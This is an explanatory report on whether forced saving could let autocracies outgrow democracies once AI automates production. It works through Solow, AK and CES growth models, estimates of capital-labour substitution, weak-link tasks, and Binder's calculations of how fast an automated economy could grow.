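# Do Forced Savings Give Autocracies an Advantage in Automated Growth?

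## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Every economy divides its yearly output between consumption and investment, which adds buildings, machines and equipment for producing more later. Suppose two countries produce the same amount this year, with the same technology and the same stock of machines. The first consumes 80 of every 100 units it produces and invests 20. The second consumes 60 and invests 40, because its government taxes heavily, caps wages and pays savers almost nothing. Economists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether the higher investment makes the second country stronger in the end, and the prospect of an economy in which machines do all the work has revived that argument.

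In economies that depend on workers, the advantage of investing more tends to run out because extra machines need people to run them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a third hammer, which adds little when its owner has only two hands. If machines could also do the worker's part, the third hammer would be useful without another worker, and a country that invested more could keep growing faster for as long as it kept investing more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investing 20 units yields growth of 10% a year and investing 40 yields 20%. If two countries start at the same size, the one that invests more will be 2.4 times the size of the other after ten years and 5.7 times after twenty.

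A gap like that would affect military power as well as living standards. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that military power rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would need no workers to build an arsenal and ever fewer soldiers to use it. A small state with automated industry could then field more firepower than a populous one without it. Uneven growth may also be dangerous well before any state has pulled ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that analysts since Thucydides have treated it, and the resulting shifts of power, as a cause of war.

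### Who makes the claim

The clearest written version of the claim is a sentence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) about the "industrial explosion", a period of very fast physical growth that would begin once AI-run robots and factories could build more robots and factories. The paper argues that this explosion would "shift power, perhaps decisively, away from democracies" if authoritarian countries can expand their industry faster. It suggests they might because they can sustain a higher saving rate and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. These advantages are separate, since a democracy could loosen its permit system without reducing consumption.

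In January 2026, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought discussed the idea on its podcast, *ForeCast*. The page for the episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, lists among their topics why authoritarian regimes "might have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion" and the possibility that such regimes lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. In March, Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, discussed on the same podcast whether autocracies can outgrow democracies after AGI, which Forethought lists as an open question.

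These summaries give a claim and a question without the steps between, so the reasoning that follows is a reconstruction from written work.

Most of the claim comes from applying Trammell's argument about families to countries. Trammell argues that once growth comes from accumulating capital, a lower saving rate means a lower growth rate, and families that persistently save more than others pull further ahead. In the past, their accumulation would have pushed interest rates down and wages up, narrowing the gap again, but full automation removes that correction. Trammell also says that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with, but this holds only if they save at similar rates. A government that can set the saving rate by decree could therefore raise its country's relative income above that proportion.

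A country that lost the race to AGI might still have time to win the other race, because AGI would not fill a country with robots overnight. Binder models the build-out and finds that output would take several years to double at first, because few automated factories exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In the invented example above, suppose that the high-investing country does not grow for two years while its rival grows at 10%, and only then begins to grow at 20%. It catches up a little over two years later. As a rule of thumb, a country that grows twice as fast as its rival needs about as long to catch up as it was delayed. This makes the strong assumption that the leader does nothing with its lead in the meantime.

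Davidson's earlier work for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also points in a different direction. It argues that if one bloc leaves the rest behind, the most likely case is the United States and its allies outgrowing the authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. The argument relies on starting size and control over technology, not forced saving. Any structural advantage for autocracies would have to compete with these other advantages.

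### The older argument about poor democracies

The claim about automation revives an argument that economists once made about poor countries. Galenson's *Labor and economic development* (1959) described two ways democracy could reduce investment. A union leader may understand that a country starting to industrialise has little to spare, but he has to win over members who want more now. Elected governments face the same pressure from voters. In the same year, Karl de Schweinitz worried that unions and labour parties would win workers so large a share of national income that too little would remain to invest, and he returned to the subject in his book *Industrialization and Democracy* (1964). The political scientist Samuel Huntington later argued similarly that parties compete for votes by putting personal consumption ahead of investment. The dilemma became known by the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's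 phrase, a "cruel choice" between rapid growth and democracy.

When Przeworski and Limongi (1993) reviewed the debate, scholars thought democracy held back growth mainly through pressure for immediate consumption. The main reply was that dictators have no particular interest in maximising output. A ruler who can squeeze consumption can spend the proceeds on palaces or police as easily as on steel mills. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that social scientists knew surprisingly little about the question. They guessed that political institutions matter for growth but that the division into democracies and dictatorships does not capture the relevant differences.

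An autocrat has at least a plausible reason to prefer the steel mills. *Regimes and industrialization*, a study of most of the world's countries over 200 years, argues that autocratic leaders favour heavy industry because they depend on different social groups, face different security threats and have different policy tools from democratic leaders. For example, a ruler who fears invasion wants factories that can make weapons.

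Supporters of the claim have changed their main example every few decades. Knutsen, in *Playing the long game*, traces the sequence from Stalin's Soviet Union to Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and then to China. He reads the best recent evidence as showing that democracies grow faster on average. Autocracies have had many real successes, but citing only those hides their many failures. Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, a pattern that Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, calls an "autocratic gamble". Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. Pritchett and Summers (2013) treat that forecast as a classic case of mistaking a country's recent growth rate for a permanent trait.

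Automation would change the older argument in at least two ways. De Schweinitz and Galenson wrote about how a poor country starts to grow, while the new claim concerns the richest countries and a race that might never stabilize. Full automation would also close one of Galenson's two routes, since unions would have little bargaining power once firms could do without workers. Pressure from voters would remain and might even grow, because people without wages would depend on whatever the state or their own capital paid them.

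### Saving, investment and how a government forces them

The saving rate is the share of a country's output that neither households nor government consume. Government consumption includes teachers' salaries and medicines. The investment rate is the share of output that goes on new buildings, machines and other capital, including what the state builds, such as power stations. The two rates can differ because countries trade.

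Write Y for output, C for household consumption, G for government consumption, I for investment, X for exports and M for imports. Everything a country produces goes to one of these uses, so

Y = C + G + I + (X − M).

Saving is S = Y − C − G. Putting the two together gives

I = S + (M − X).

A country that imports more than it exports has to borrow the difference (or sell assets to cover it). So, leaving aside income from past investments abroad, investment equals saving plus net borrowing from abroad. If a country produces 100, and its households consume 55 and its government 15, it saves 30. It can invest 33 only if foreigners supply the other 3.

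This accounting holds under any regime, but it complicates the claim. A government can hold consumption down and still fail to build much at home. If the country saves 45 and invests 40, it sends the other 5 abroad, where the money may pay for a rival's factories. A country whose voters refuse to save can still invest heavily if someone will lend to it. Not every country can do this at once, because the world as a whole has no one to borrow from.

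Both rates are gross unless described as net, so they include the replacement of worn-out capital. Suppose each of the two countries initially loses 15 units of capital a year to wear. The one that invests 20 adds only 5 to its stock, while the one that invests 40 adds 25. Twice the gross investment therefore gives five times the net addition, at least until the larger stock starts losing more to wear. An economy full of computers would also have to replace a larger share of its capital each year. Trammell cites an estimate that the chips used for AI lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10% for capital in general.

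Forced saving is saving that households would not have chosen. Governments have several ways to bring it about:

- Through taxes, the state takes part of household income and spends it on railways or power stations.
- Under price controls, it can buy food from farmers below its market value, sell it for more and invest the difference.
- Compulsory deposits oblige workers or their employers to pay part of each wage into an account that the worker cannot touch for years.
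- Wage limits hold pay below what workers would otherwise earn, which leaves firms with larger profits to reinvest.
- Requisition is plain seizure, where officials take grain or materials without paying a fair price.
- Financial repression holds deposit interest rates below market level, so that savers subsidise the borrowers whom the state favours.

None of these tools works perfectly. A worker with a compulsory account may save less voluntarily, so total saving rises by less than the deposits. The effect of financial repression is especially ambiguous, because a low interest rate moves income from savers to firms but could also lead households to save less. Democracies use such tools too. All of them tax, and Australia requires employers to pay into retirement accounts for their workers.

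Capital mobilisation includes raising saving, but it also means steering savings, land, energy and labour into projects that the government has chosen. Misallocation occurs when the state puts these resources where they produce less than they could elsewhere. This can reduce total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. If a country doubles its machines and its workforce, TFP stays the same if output also doubles, but falls by a quarter if output rises by only half.

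The terms for regimes are less precise. In this report, an autocracy is a regime without regular, competitive elections for the offices that make policy, and a democracy is one with them. Most studies score countries on a scale, because many fall between the two and some change from one to the other. South Korea, for example, began its industrial rise under autocratic rule and became a democracy in the late 1980s.

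### The five premises

For forced saving to give autocracies an advantage in automated growth, five things have to be true.

1. Autocracies can invest a larger share of output than democracies, and they do. Cross-country data could refute this by showing no difference between otherwise similar countries, or a difference that comes down to a handful of famous cases.

2. Under full automation, that share sets the growth rate. Full automation means that capital can produce every good, or a close substitute for it, without human labour. The premise fails if some essential input, such as energy, land or a stubborn set of human tasks, cannot grow along with the machines. The shortage would have to bite early, though. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

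3. Compelled investment becomes productive capital. A state that invests 40 units and wastes half of them adds no more than a state that invests 20 well. Evidence that forced investment reliably brings falling returns would count heavily here, unless AI planners could be expected to do better than human ones.

4. A faster-growing stock of capital becomes a lasting lead. Here the risk is that other countries copy the leader's technology, trade with one another or combine against it. RAND sets out two opposing views of an early lead in AGI. On one, rivals invest and imitate until the advantage wears away, and only the speed is in doubt. On the other, AGI differs enough from past technologies for a leader to entrench itself permanently. The premise needs something close to the latter.

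5. Democracies cannot or will not match the higher rate. Their present habits are weak evidence for this. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, Binder notes, partly because new factories would have no one to staff them. Automation would make reinvestment far more rewarding, and he expects countries to reinvest most of their output in order to keep up with one another. His interview with Forethought covers why competition makes low-growth restraint unstable. But elected governments may also want to slow things down, and Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* raises the possibility that democratic institutions would prevent such growth from ever happening. What would refute the premise is evidence that voters accept large increases in investment when the stakes or the returns are high enough.

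## When more saving raises growth permanently

For economies that still need workers, standard growth theory contradicts the second premise. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow showed that saving more makes a country richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate. His derivation shows which assumption full automation would remove.

### A richer country, but not a faster-growing one

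Suppose a country produces output with capital and labour, and doubling both doubles output. Let k be capital per worker and f(k) be output per worker. Capital has diminishing returns, so each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before.

Each year the country invests a fraction s of its output, which adds s·f(k) to capital per worker. It also loses some. A fraction δ of the stock wears out, and if the workforce grows at a rate n, the existing machines have to stretch across more people. Capital per worker therefore changes each year by

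s·f(k) − (δ + n)k.

A country with few machines gets a lot of output from each one, so investment exceeds the losses and k rises. But the losses grow in proportion to k, while investment grows more slowly because of diminishing returns. Eventually the two are equal and k stops changing, which economists call the steady state. From then on, total output grows at the same rate as the workforce, n, whatever the saving rate.

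Now suppose the government doubles s. Investment exceeds the losses again and k rises, until the losses on the larger stock absorb all the extra investment. The country ends up with a higher income but its old growth rate. Better technology can keep income per worker rising, but the saving rate doesn't affect how fast it rises. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) said that the permanent growth of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress.

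To put numbers on this, economists often use the Cobb-Douglas function, f(k) = k^α, where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Setting investment equal to the losses gives a steady-state income per worker of

y* = (s/(δ + n))^(α/(1−α)).

If capital's share is one third, the exponent is one half, so income rises with the square root of the saving rate. A country that doubles its saving rate from 20% to 40% ends up with about 41% more income.

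Its people gain much less than that. They consume only the fraction 1 − s of output, so their long-run consumption is proportional to (1 − s)√s, which peaks at a saving rate of one third. This is the "golden rule" rate, and in the Cobb-Douglas case it equals capital's share of income. Moving from 20% to 40% raises long-run consumption by only 6%, and at 50% it would be slightly lower than at 20%. A government that cares about living standards therefore has no reason to force saving above a third. A government that wants output for its army might still force saving higher, because output keeps rising with s even after consumption starts to fall.

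The adjustment to a higher saving rate takes decades. Suppose capital wears out at 5% a year, the workforce grows at 1% and technology adds 2%. The economy then closes about 5.3% of the remaining gap to its new long-run path each year (two thirds of the sum of those three rates), so it closes half the gap in about 13 years. If it was growing at 3% before the government doubled the saving rate, its growth jumps to about 5.7%. Twenty years later it is still growing at slightly over 3.5%. Anyone who watched only the first decade could easily mistake the faster growth for a permanent change.

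Real economies may adjust even more slowly. McQuinn and Whelan note in *Conditional Convergence Revisited* that early cross-country studies found speeds well below what Solow's model predicts, but they argue that the usual statistical methods underestimate the speed when technology fluctuates randomly. If the true speed were 2% a year, half the adjustment would take about 35 years. Slow adjustment helps the high-saving country by keeping its growth above normal for longer.

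### Growth from capital alone

Before Solow, many economists used a theory that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had developed separately in the 1930s and 1940s. It assumes that technology fixes the amount of capital needed to produce a unit of output. If a country needs 4 units of capital for each unit of yearly output, it must add capital worth 20% of its output to grow by 5%. Planners in poor countries used the theory to calculate how much saving a growth target would require. Solow recalled that it implied a country with surplus labour could double its growth by doubling its saving rate, perhaps through the public budget, which he found implausible.

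Forced saving raises growth for as long as there are idle workers to run the new machines. Once they all have jobs, forced saving looks even worse with fixed proportions of capital and labour than it does in Solow's own model. Suppose a country saves enough to expand its capital by 8% a year, but its workforce grows by only 2%. Solow showed that the share of capital in use would then fall towards 2/8, the ratio of the two growth rates, so three quarters of the machines would eventually stand idle.

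The AK model drops labour altogether. Output is simply Y = AK, where A is the yearly output from a unit of capital, and it stays the same however much capital there is. The country adds sAK to its stock each year and loses δK, so capital and output both grow at

g = sA − δ.

The saving rate now sets the growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 0.30 and δ = 0.05. A country that saves 20% grows at 1% a year, and one that saves 40% grows at 7%. Doubling the saving rate multiplies growth by seven because both countries must save about 17% just to replace worn-out capital. If they start equal and growth compounds continuously, the high saver is about 3.3 times as large after 20 years. In Solow's model, the same doubling of saving makes the high saver at most 41% larger.

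In a footnote to his paper, Solow identified what separates the two models. He was explaining why his result did not conflict with an earlier theorem he had developed with Paul Samuelson, in which every commodity helps to produce every other. The reason, he wrote, is that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". A factory that builds robots able to do any worker's job would be almost exactly a case of capital producing labour, and the economy would be like a labour-surplus country whose surplus never runs out.

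### Where the two models meet

Where an economy falls between these two cases depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, firms raise their capital per worker by σ%. At σ = 0, firms use capital and labour in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 the production function is Cobb-Douglas.

A function that holds σ constant connects the cases. Write Y₀, K₀ and L₀ for the starting levels of output, capital and labour, and α for capital's starting share of income. Then

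Y = Y₀[α(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Now hold the workforce fixed and let capital grow without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, the capital term shrinks to nothing and output hits a ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and a capital share of one third, an infinite supply of machines would raise output by only 50%. If σ is above one, ρ is positive and the labour term becomes negligible instead. Output per unit of capital still falls, but never below a floor of

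(Y₀/K₀)·α^(σ/(σ−1)).

In the long run the economy behaves like an AK economy with this floor in place of A. Output per worker grows forever if the saving rate times the floor exceeds δ + n. Solow drew this possibility in 1956 as an economy so productive and thrifty that capital per worker grows without limit.

Even with an elasticity above one, the floor may be too low to sustain growth. In an economy with no population growth or technical progress, a capital share of one third and capital worth 2.5 years of output, the floor is about 0.044 at σ = 2. A country saving 40% of its output would eventually add less than 2% a year to its capital while 5% wore out. Even if capital were a perfect substitute for labour, the floor would be about 0.13, and saving 40% would barely cover the wear. The AK example used a floor of 0.30. Premise 2 gives rapid growth only if machines replace workers and also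 yield considerably more per unit than an extra unit of capital yields today.

Under this condition, the saving rate can also determine whether a country keeps growing at all. If the floor were 0.20, a country saving 20% would eventually stop growing, because its saving would add only 4% a year to its capital in the long run, too little to replace what wears out. A country with the same technology that saved 40% would grow at 3% a year indefinitely.

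### Capital and labour so far

Economists have estimated σ thousands of times, and the results mostly fall below one. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run figure for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They found that researchers tend to publish large, statistically significant estimates and leave out the rest. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to better methods lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. The choice of better methods is partly a matter of judgement, but both reviews reject a value of one. Some economists also attribute the Soviet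 slowdown to a low elasticity.

Trammell and Patel add evidence, independent of these regressions, that machines cannot easily replace people. Capital's share of income has stayed fairly stable for centuries while the amount of capital has grown enormously, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labour. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

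Computers show the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that payments to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% of American private business income around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The quantity of computing grew enormously, but the value of each unit fell faster. That may be changing. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Patel pointed out that renting an Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, costs more than it did three years earlier, although newer chips are better and far more computing power exists. The rise in both price and quantity suggests that AI is creating uses for computing faster than the supply grows.

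Past estimates of σ all come from economies where people work somewhere along each supply chain, so they don't show what σ would be after full automation. Trammell told Patel that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is only about 50% across the whole chain, including the labour that went into the machines. The historical evidence strongly supports Solow's result as a description of the past, and it gives no reason to expect forced saving to raise growth permanently before automation is nearly complete.

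### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel expect growth to depend on the saving rate because they argue that automation would make capital and labour substitutes. Their argument requires only that production be possible without workers, so people could still work and even earn high wages. They present the link between saving and growth as a drawback of taxing capital, but it applies equally to any policy that changes how much a country saves.

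A single improvement in technology raises income once in Solow's model, but in an AK economy it raises A and therefore the growth rate. Growth has not accelerated this way in the past, which Trammell and Patel treat as further evidence that labour has been a bottleneck. A higher A also widens the growth gap between two countries with different saving rates. If A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60 in the earlier example, the high saver would grow 12 percentage points faster than the other country instead of 6.

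Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar production function by another route. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality may be supplementary. Firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks, because computing power would be wasted on expanding some of them while the number of people limited the others. After that, output is a constant times computing power, plus whatever people contribute, and it grows at the same rate as computing power.

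This provides half of premise 2. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so saving cannot change it in his model. The other half requires assuming that a country can turn extra savings into proportionally more chips, power plants and robots. If the limit is the know-how to make advanced chips, forced saving will mostly bid up the price of those chips.

### Tasks that stay human

The most developed objection is that automation will remain incomplete, and that the tasks still done by humans will hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". They split production into tasks and set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. If machines became infinitely productive at all the cognitive work people now do, which accounts for about a third of American GDP, output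 would rise by only 18%, because the other two thirds of the economy would be no more productive than before.

They then ask what happens if machines can never do 5% of tasks, perhaps including running a kindergarten class or calming a dementia patient at night. Their formula implies that infinite productivity in all other tasks would raise output about 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs. Binder's calculation gave a twentyfold increase because it has displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. Either way, those tasks limit output, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, the model turns into an AK economy with a rising A, and growth explodes.

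So the long-run effect of saving depends on the last few percent of tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this idea. Jones's critics mostly accept his logic but disagree about the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come earlier and therefore predicts much faster growth than Jones does.

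Jones and Tonetti's model is not a direct test of the claim about autocracies, because it fixes investment in physical capital at 20% of output. Even if output had a permanent ceiling, a country with a higher saving rate would reach it sooner. At the growth rates in the AK example, the country saving 40% would reach 3.6 times its starting output in about 18 years, while the country saving 20% would need about 128. For most military purposes, a lead that lasts a century is close enough to permanent. These figures are rough, because growth would slow as each country approached the ceiling.

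Trammell objects to models of this kind for a different reason. On a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group, he argued that work does not divide neatly into tasks that machines can take over one by one. His example is a researcher who has to email him an explanation and then discuss it on a call. An AI could write the email, but she would then have to learn its wording before the call, so it is quicker to write the email herself. Automation saves her work only if it covers the call as well. If much of the economy works this way, capital-driven growth would arrive later and more abruptly than task-based models predict. A country that forced its people to save could gain little for years and then see the returns jump.

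### Goods people want from people

Some work may stay human because buyers want a person to do it. Imas described to Patel an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints and offered much more for a unique print by a person than for a unique print by an AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered far less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks this suggests that people value a connection with the maker, and he expects them to value it with doctors and tutors too. If machines made everything else nearly free, people might spend most of their income on human services, and a higher saving rate cannot increase the supply of those.

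Trammell thinks spending could shift mostly to services performed by humans, but he expects that it won't. He imagines a Mongolian of several centuries ago predicting that, once horses and yurts were plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, new products appeared, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The objection is even weaker for a contest between states, because a country short of human performers can keep doubling its output of steel and drones, which is the kind of output that would shift the balance of power.

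New goods also cause a problem for premise 2. Trammell asked Epoch AI's listeners to picture an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses would count as doubling consumption, but no number of horses would give their owner what an ordinary American has now. Similarly, a state that used forced saving to multiply its existing machines could report 7% growth and still fall behind a country that kept inventing new ones. In a note to his essay with Patel, Trammell adds that new goods might slow or even block the acceleration he expects from capital-driven growth. He knows of nobody else who has modelled this effect, and he doubts it would be permanent.

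### Land and natural resources

Even a fully automated economy needs land, minerals and energy. Solow acknowledged that his model leaves out scarce resources that people cannot make more of, such as land. Including such a resource brings back diminishing returns even if machines do all the work, so more saving cannot raise growth permanently.

How soon this would matter depends largely on the share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of around 5% worldwide. If capital earns the other 95% in the Cobb-Douglas function, a thousandfold increase in capital would reduce output per unit of capital by only 29%. Growth would still end in a steady state, but doubling the saving rate would raise steady-state output about 500,000-fold, compared with 41% in the ordinary Solow model. The economy would take centuries to get even halfway there.

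This calculation is weak because Cobb-Douglas holds the resource share at 5% however scarce land and energy become. If machines cannot easily substitute for land and energy, the share would rise as these ran short, and growth would slow much earlier. Trammell and Patel expect the share to reach 100% eventually, once the world is full of solar panels and robot factories, though they think it may stay low for a long time. Restrepo suggests that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would postpone the limit further.

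## How fast a fully automated economy could grow, and what consumption costs it

Today, an extra unit of capital adds at most about 0.13 units of output a year, too little for saving alone to sustain rapid growth. Full automation could raise that figure a lot. Robots would cost far less than the wages they replaced, so industries could put more of their revenue into new capital, and the economy could build machines instead of houses and shops. Binder estimates the effect in the essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using official records of what American industries buy and own.

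### Machines that make machines

Imagine an economy that has no workers and produces only machines and factory buildings, which never wear out. Making one machine a year takes the use of one machine and one building. Putting up one building a year takes the use of two machines, say a crane and an excavator.

Suppose a fully automated economy starts with 200 machines and 100 buildings. Half the machines, working in the 100 buildings, make 100 new machines in a year, and the other half put up 50 new buildings. Both stocks grow by 50%, and the economy can repeat this the next year. No other way of dividing the work sustains faster growth, so 50% is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

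For more than two products, it is easier to use a matrix. Let each column of B list the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit a year, first of machines and then of buildings:

B = [1 2; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If x lists the yearly output of each product, the economy uses a capital stock of Bx. For every stock to grow at the same rate g, output must equal g times the stock:

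x = gBx.

So x is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue 1/g, meaning that B rescales this mix of products without changing its proportions. The largest eigenvalue of this B is 2, so g = 1/2 and the mix is two machines to one building. The other eigenvalue would require a negative quantity of one product.

A real economy also uses up materials and wears out equipment. Let A be the matrix of materials used per unit of output, such as the steel in a car, and let D be the matrix of worn-out capital replaced per unit of output. Then x = Ax + Dx + gBx, and 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix.

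### Binder's estimate

Binder fills in these matrices for 398 American industries, using 2017 government tables of purchases between industries, along with data on each industry's equipment, buildings and depreciation. He adds two industries, one that makes robot bodies at $30,000 each and one that sells computing. Every industry has to buy computing in place of its workers, and robots too where the work is physical. At $30 an hour, a robot working almost continuously would do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

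The table gives his annual growth rates, compounded continuously, so a rate of 0.59 multiplies output by about 1.8 in a year and doubles it in 1.2 years. Each row adds a cost to those counted in the row above.

| | Plants used as now | Emergency use | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
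| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency use means running every plant day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. In the last column, plants never pause. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. He assumes average delays of a month for equipment and six months for buildings. These delays matter because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, which is a large loss when everything else doubles in a year.

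Robots and computing are the least certain inputs. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, his figures show the emergency rate falling by about two fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46. Yet Binder later wrote in AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

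Differences in countries' industrial structures could matter as much as differences in saving. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and gets 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. On those figures, Germany would have to reinvest all its net output to grow as fast as France would by reinvesting 57%. All 18 countries are democracies, so the comparison doesn't show how fast China's industrial structure could reproduce itself.

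Energy policy also affects growth. At emergency use and before accounting for construction delays, an economy running on nuclear power grows at 0.50 a year and one running on solar panels and batteries at 0.45, using projected 2030 costs. One that keeps burning fossil fuels grows at 0.58, even if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital. A government that ignored the climate could therefore grow its economy faster by around 0.1 a year without saving more.

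### How much people would choose to save

Every row of the table except the last assumes that people consume nothing. To estimate how much they would consume, Binder uses a rule that the economist Frank Ramsey derived in the 1920s.

Suppose people can consume a unit of output now or invest it at a return of r a year. They value consumption next year less for two reasons. First, they discount the future at a rate ρ, out of impatience or because they may not live to see it. Second, they expect to be richer, and extra consumption is worth less to the rich. If a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of a further unit by η%, consumption growth of g lowers it by ηg a year. People keep postponing consumption until the return just makes up for both losses, r = ρ + ηg, which gives

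g = (r − ρ)/η.

In a fully automated economy, r is the von Neumann growth rate. If people save a share s of net output, which is output after replacing worn-out capital, the economy grows at s·r. The share they choose is therefore

s = g/r = (1 − ρ/r)/η.

When r is much larger than ρ, the share of net output that people save is close to 1/η. Binder's growth rates of 0.32 and 0.57 fit η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 10%, since (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 is about 0.33 and (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 is about 0.57. With those values, people would voluntarily save 55% and 60% of net output.

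This makes the case for coercion much weaker. If r is 0.59 and capital wears out at 10% a year, an autocracy that forces its people to save 90% of net output grows at 0.53. A democracy that keeps investing a fifth of its gross output, roughly today's rate, grows at only 0.04. But if its citizens follow the Ramsey rule, it grows at 0.33, and the gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.20. Assuming that the democracy keeps saving at today's rate would therefore overstate the autocracy's advantage more than twofold.

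A gap of 0.20 would still double the size of the autocracy's economy relative to the democracy's about every three and a half years, because even a moderate difference in saving has a large effect when capital reproduces itself this fast.

How much people would save depends heavily on η. Binder cites estimates from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose answers averaged 1.35. With the same r and ρ as before, people would save 83% of net output at η = 1 but only 42% at η = 2, so a dictator could add little to saving in the first case. Economists have estimated η in a world where investments return a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether those estimates would hold at a return of 59%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he has no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy. He expects an arms race to push saving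 up, and attractive new goods or fear of a catastrophe to push it down.

The rule also describes people who own capital and receive its full return, so we can learn little from it about citizens who own none and live on payments from the state.

### Two countries, one saving twice as much

Binder gives an example of how quickly different saving rates could make one country's economy larger than another's. Two countries start at the same size, and each would grow at 0.80 a year if it reinvested everything. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first economy is e^(0.4 × 2) ≈ 2.2 times as large as the second.

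This example assumes that the second country invests half of its net output. The gap is wider if it invests half of its gross output instead. If capital wears out at 10% a year, gross output is 0.90 per unit of capital. The country that invests all of it still grows at 0.80, but the one that invests half grows at 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so after two years the first economy is about 2.5 times as large as the second. If capital were mostly computer chips that wore out at 30% a year, and net output per unit of capital were the same, it would be 3.0 times as large.

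People in the country that saves more wouldn't have to wait very long before they also consumed more. Suppose r is 0.59, and one country saves 90% of net output while the other saves 50%. The first starts with a fifth of the other's consumption, but it catches up in a little under seven years and consumes more from then on. A regime that could hold down consumption for that long might not need to keep doing so afterwards.

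### Changing what the economy makes

These calculations assume that both countries already produce the right mix of goods. Suppose a country in the toy economy starts with 100 machines and 200 buildings instead of 200 machines and 100 buildings. It has just as many capital goods, but the most it can do in the first year is make 100 more machines, so it grows by a third instead of a half. Its saving rate is already 100%, so it cannot grow faster by saving more.

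The United States has the same problem on a larger scale. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output rises from 1.1% now to 17%, primary metals' from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction's from 4.7% to 19.5%. Raising the saving rate would not enable American restaurants and hospitals to make lathes.

Binder estimates how long the change would take by modeling a planner who starts with today's American economy, divided into 71 sectors, and chooses what each should build. The planner is not allowed to reduce living standards. Binder measures progress by energy production, the slowest to expand of the sectors that matter most for growth. With emergency use of plants and no construction delays, energy production doubles in 2.4 years. Realistic delays extend that to about four years.

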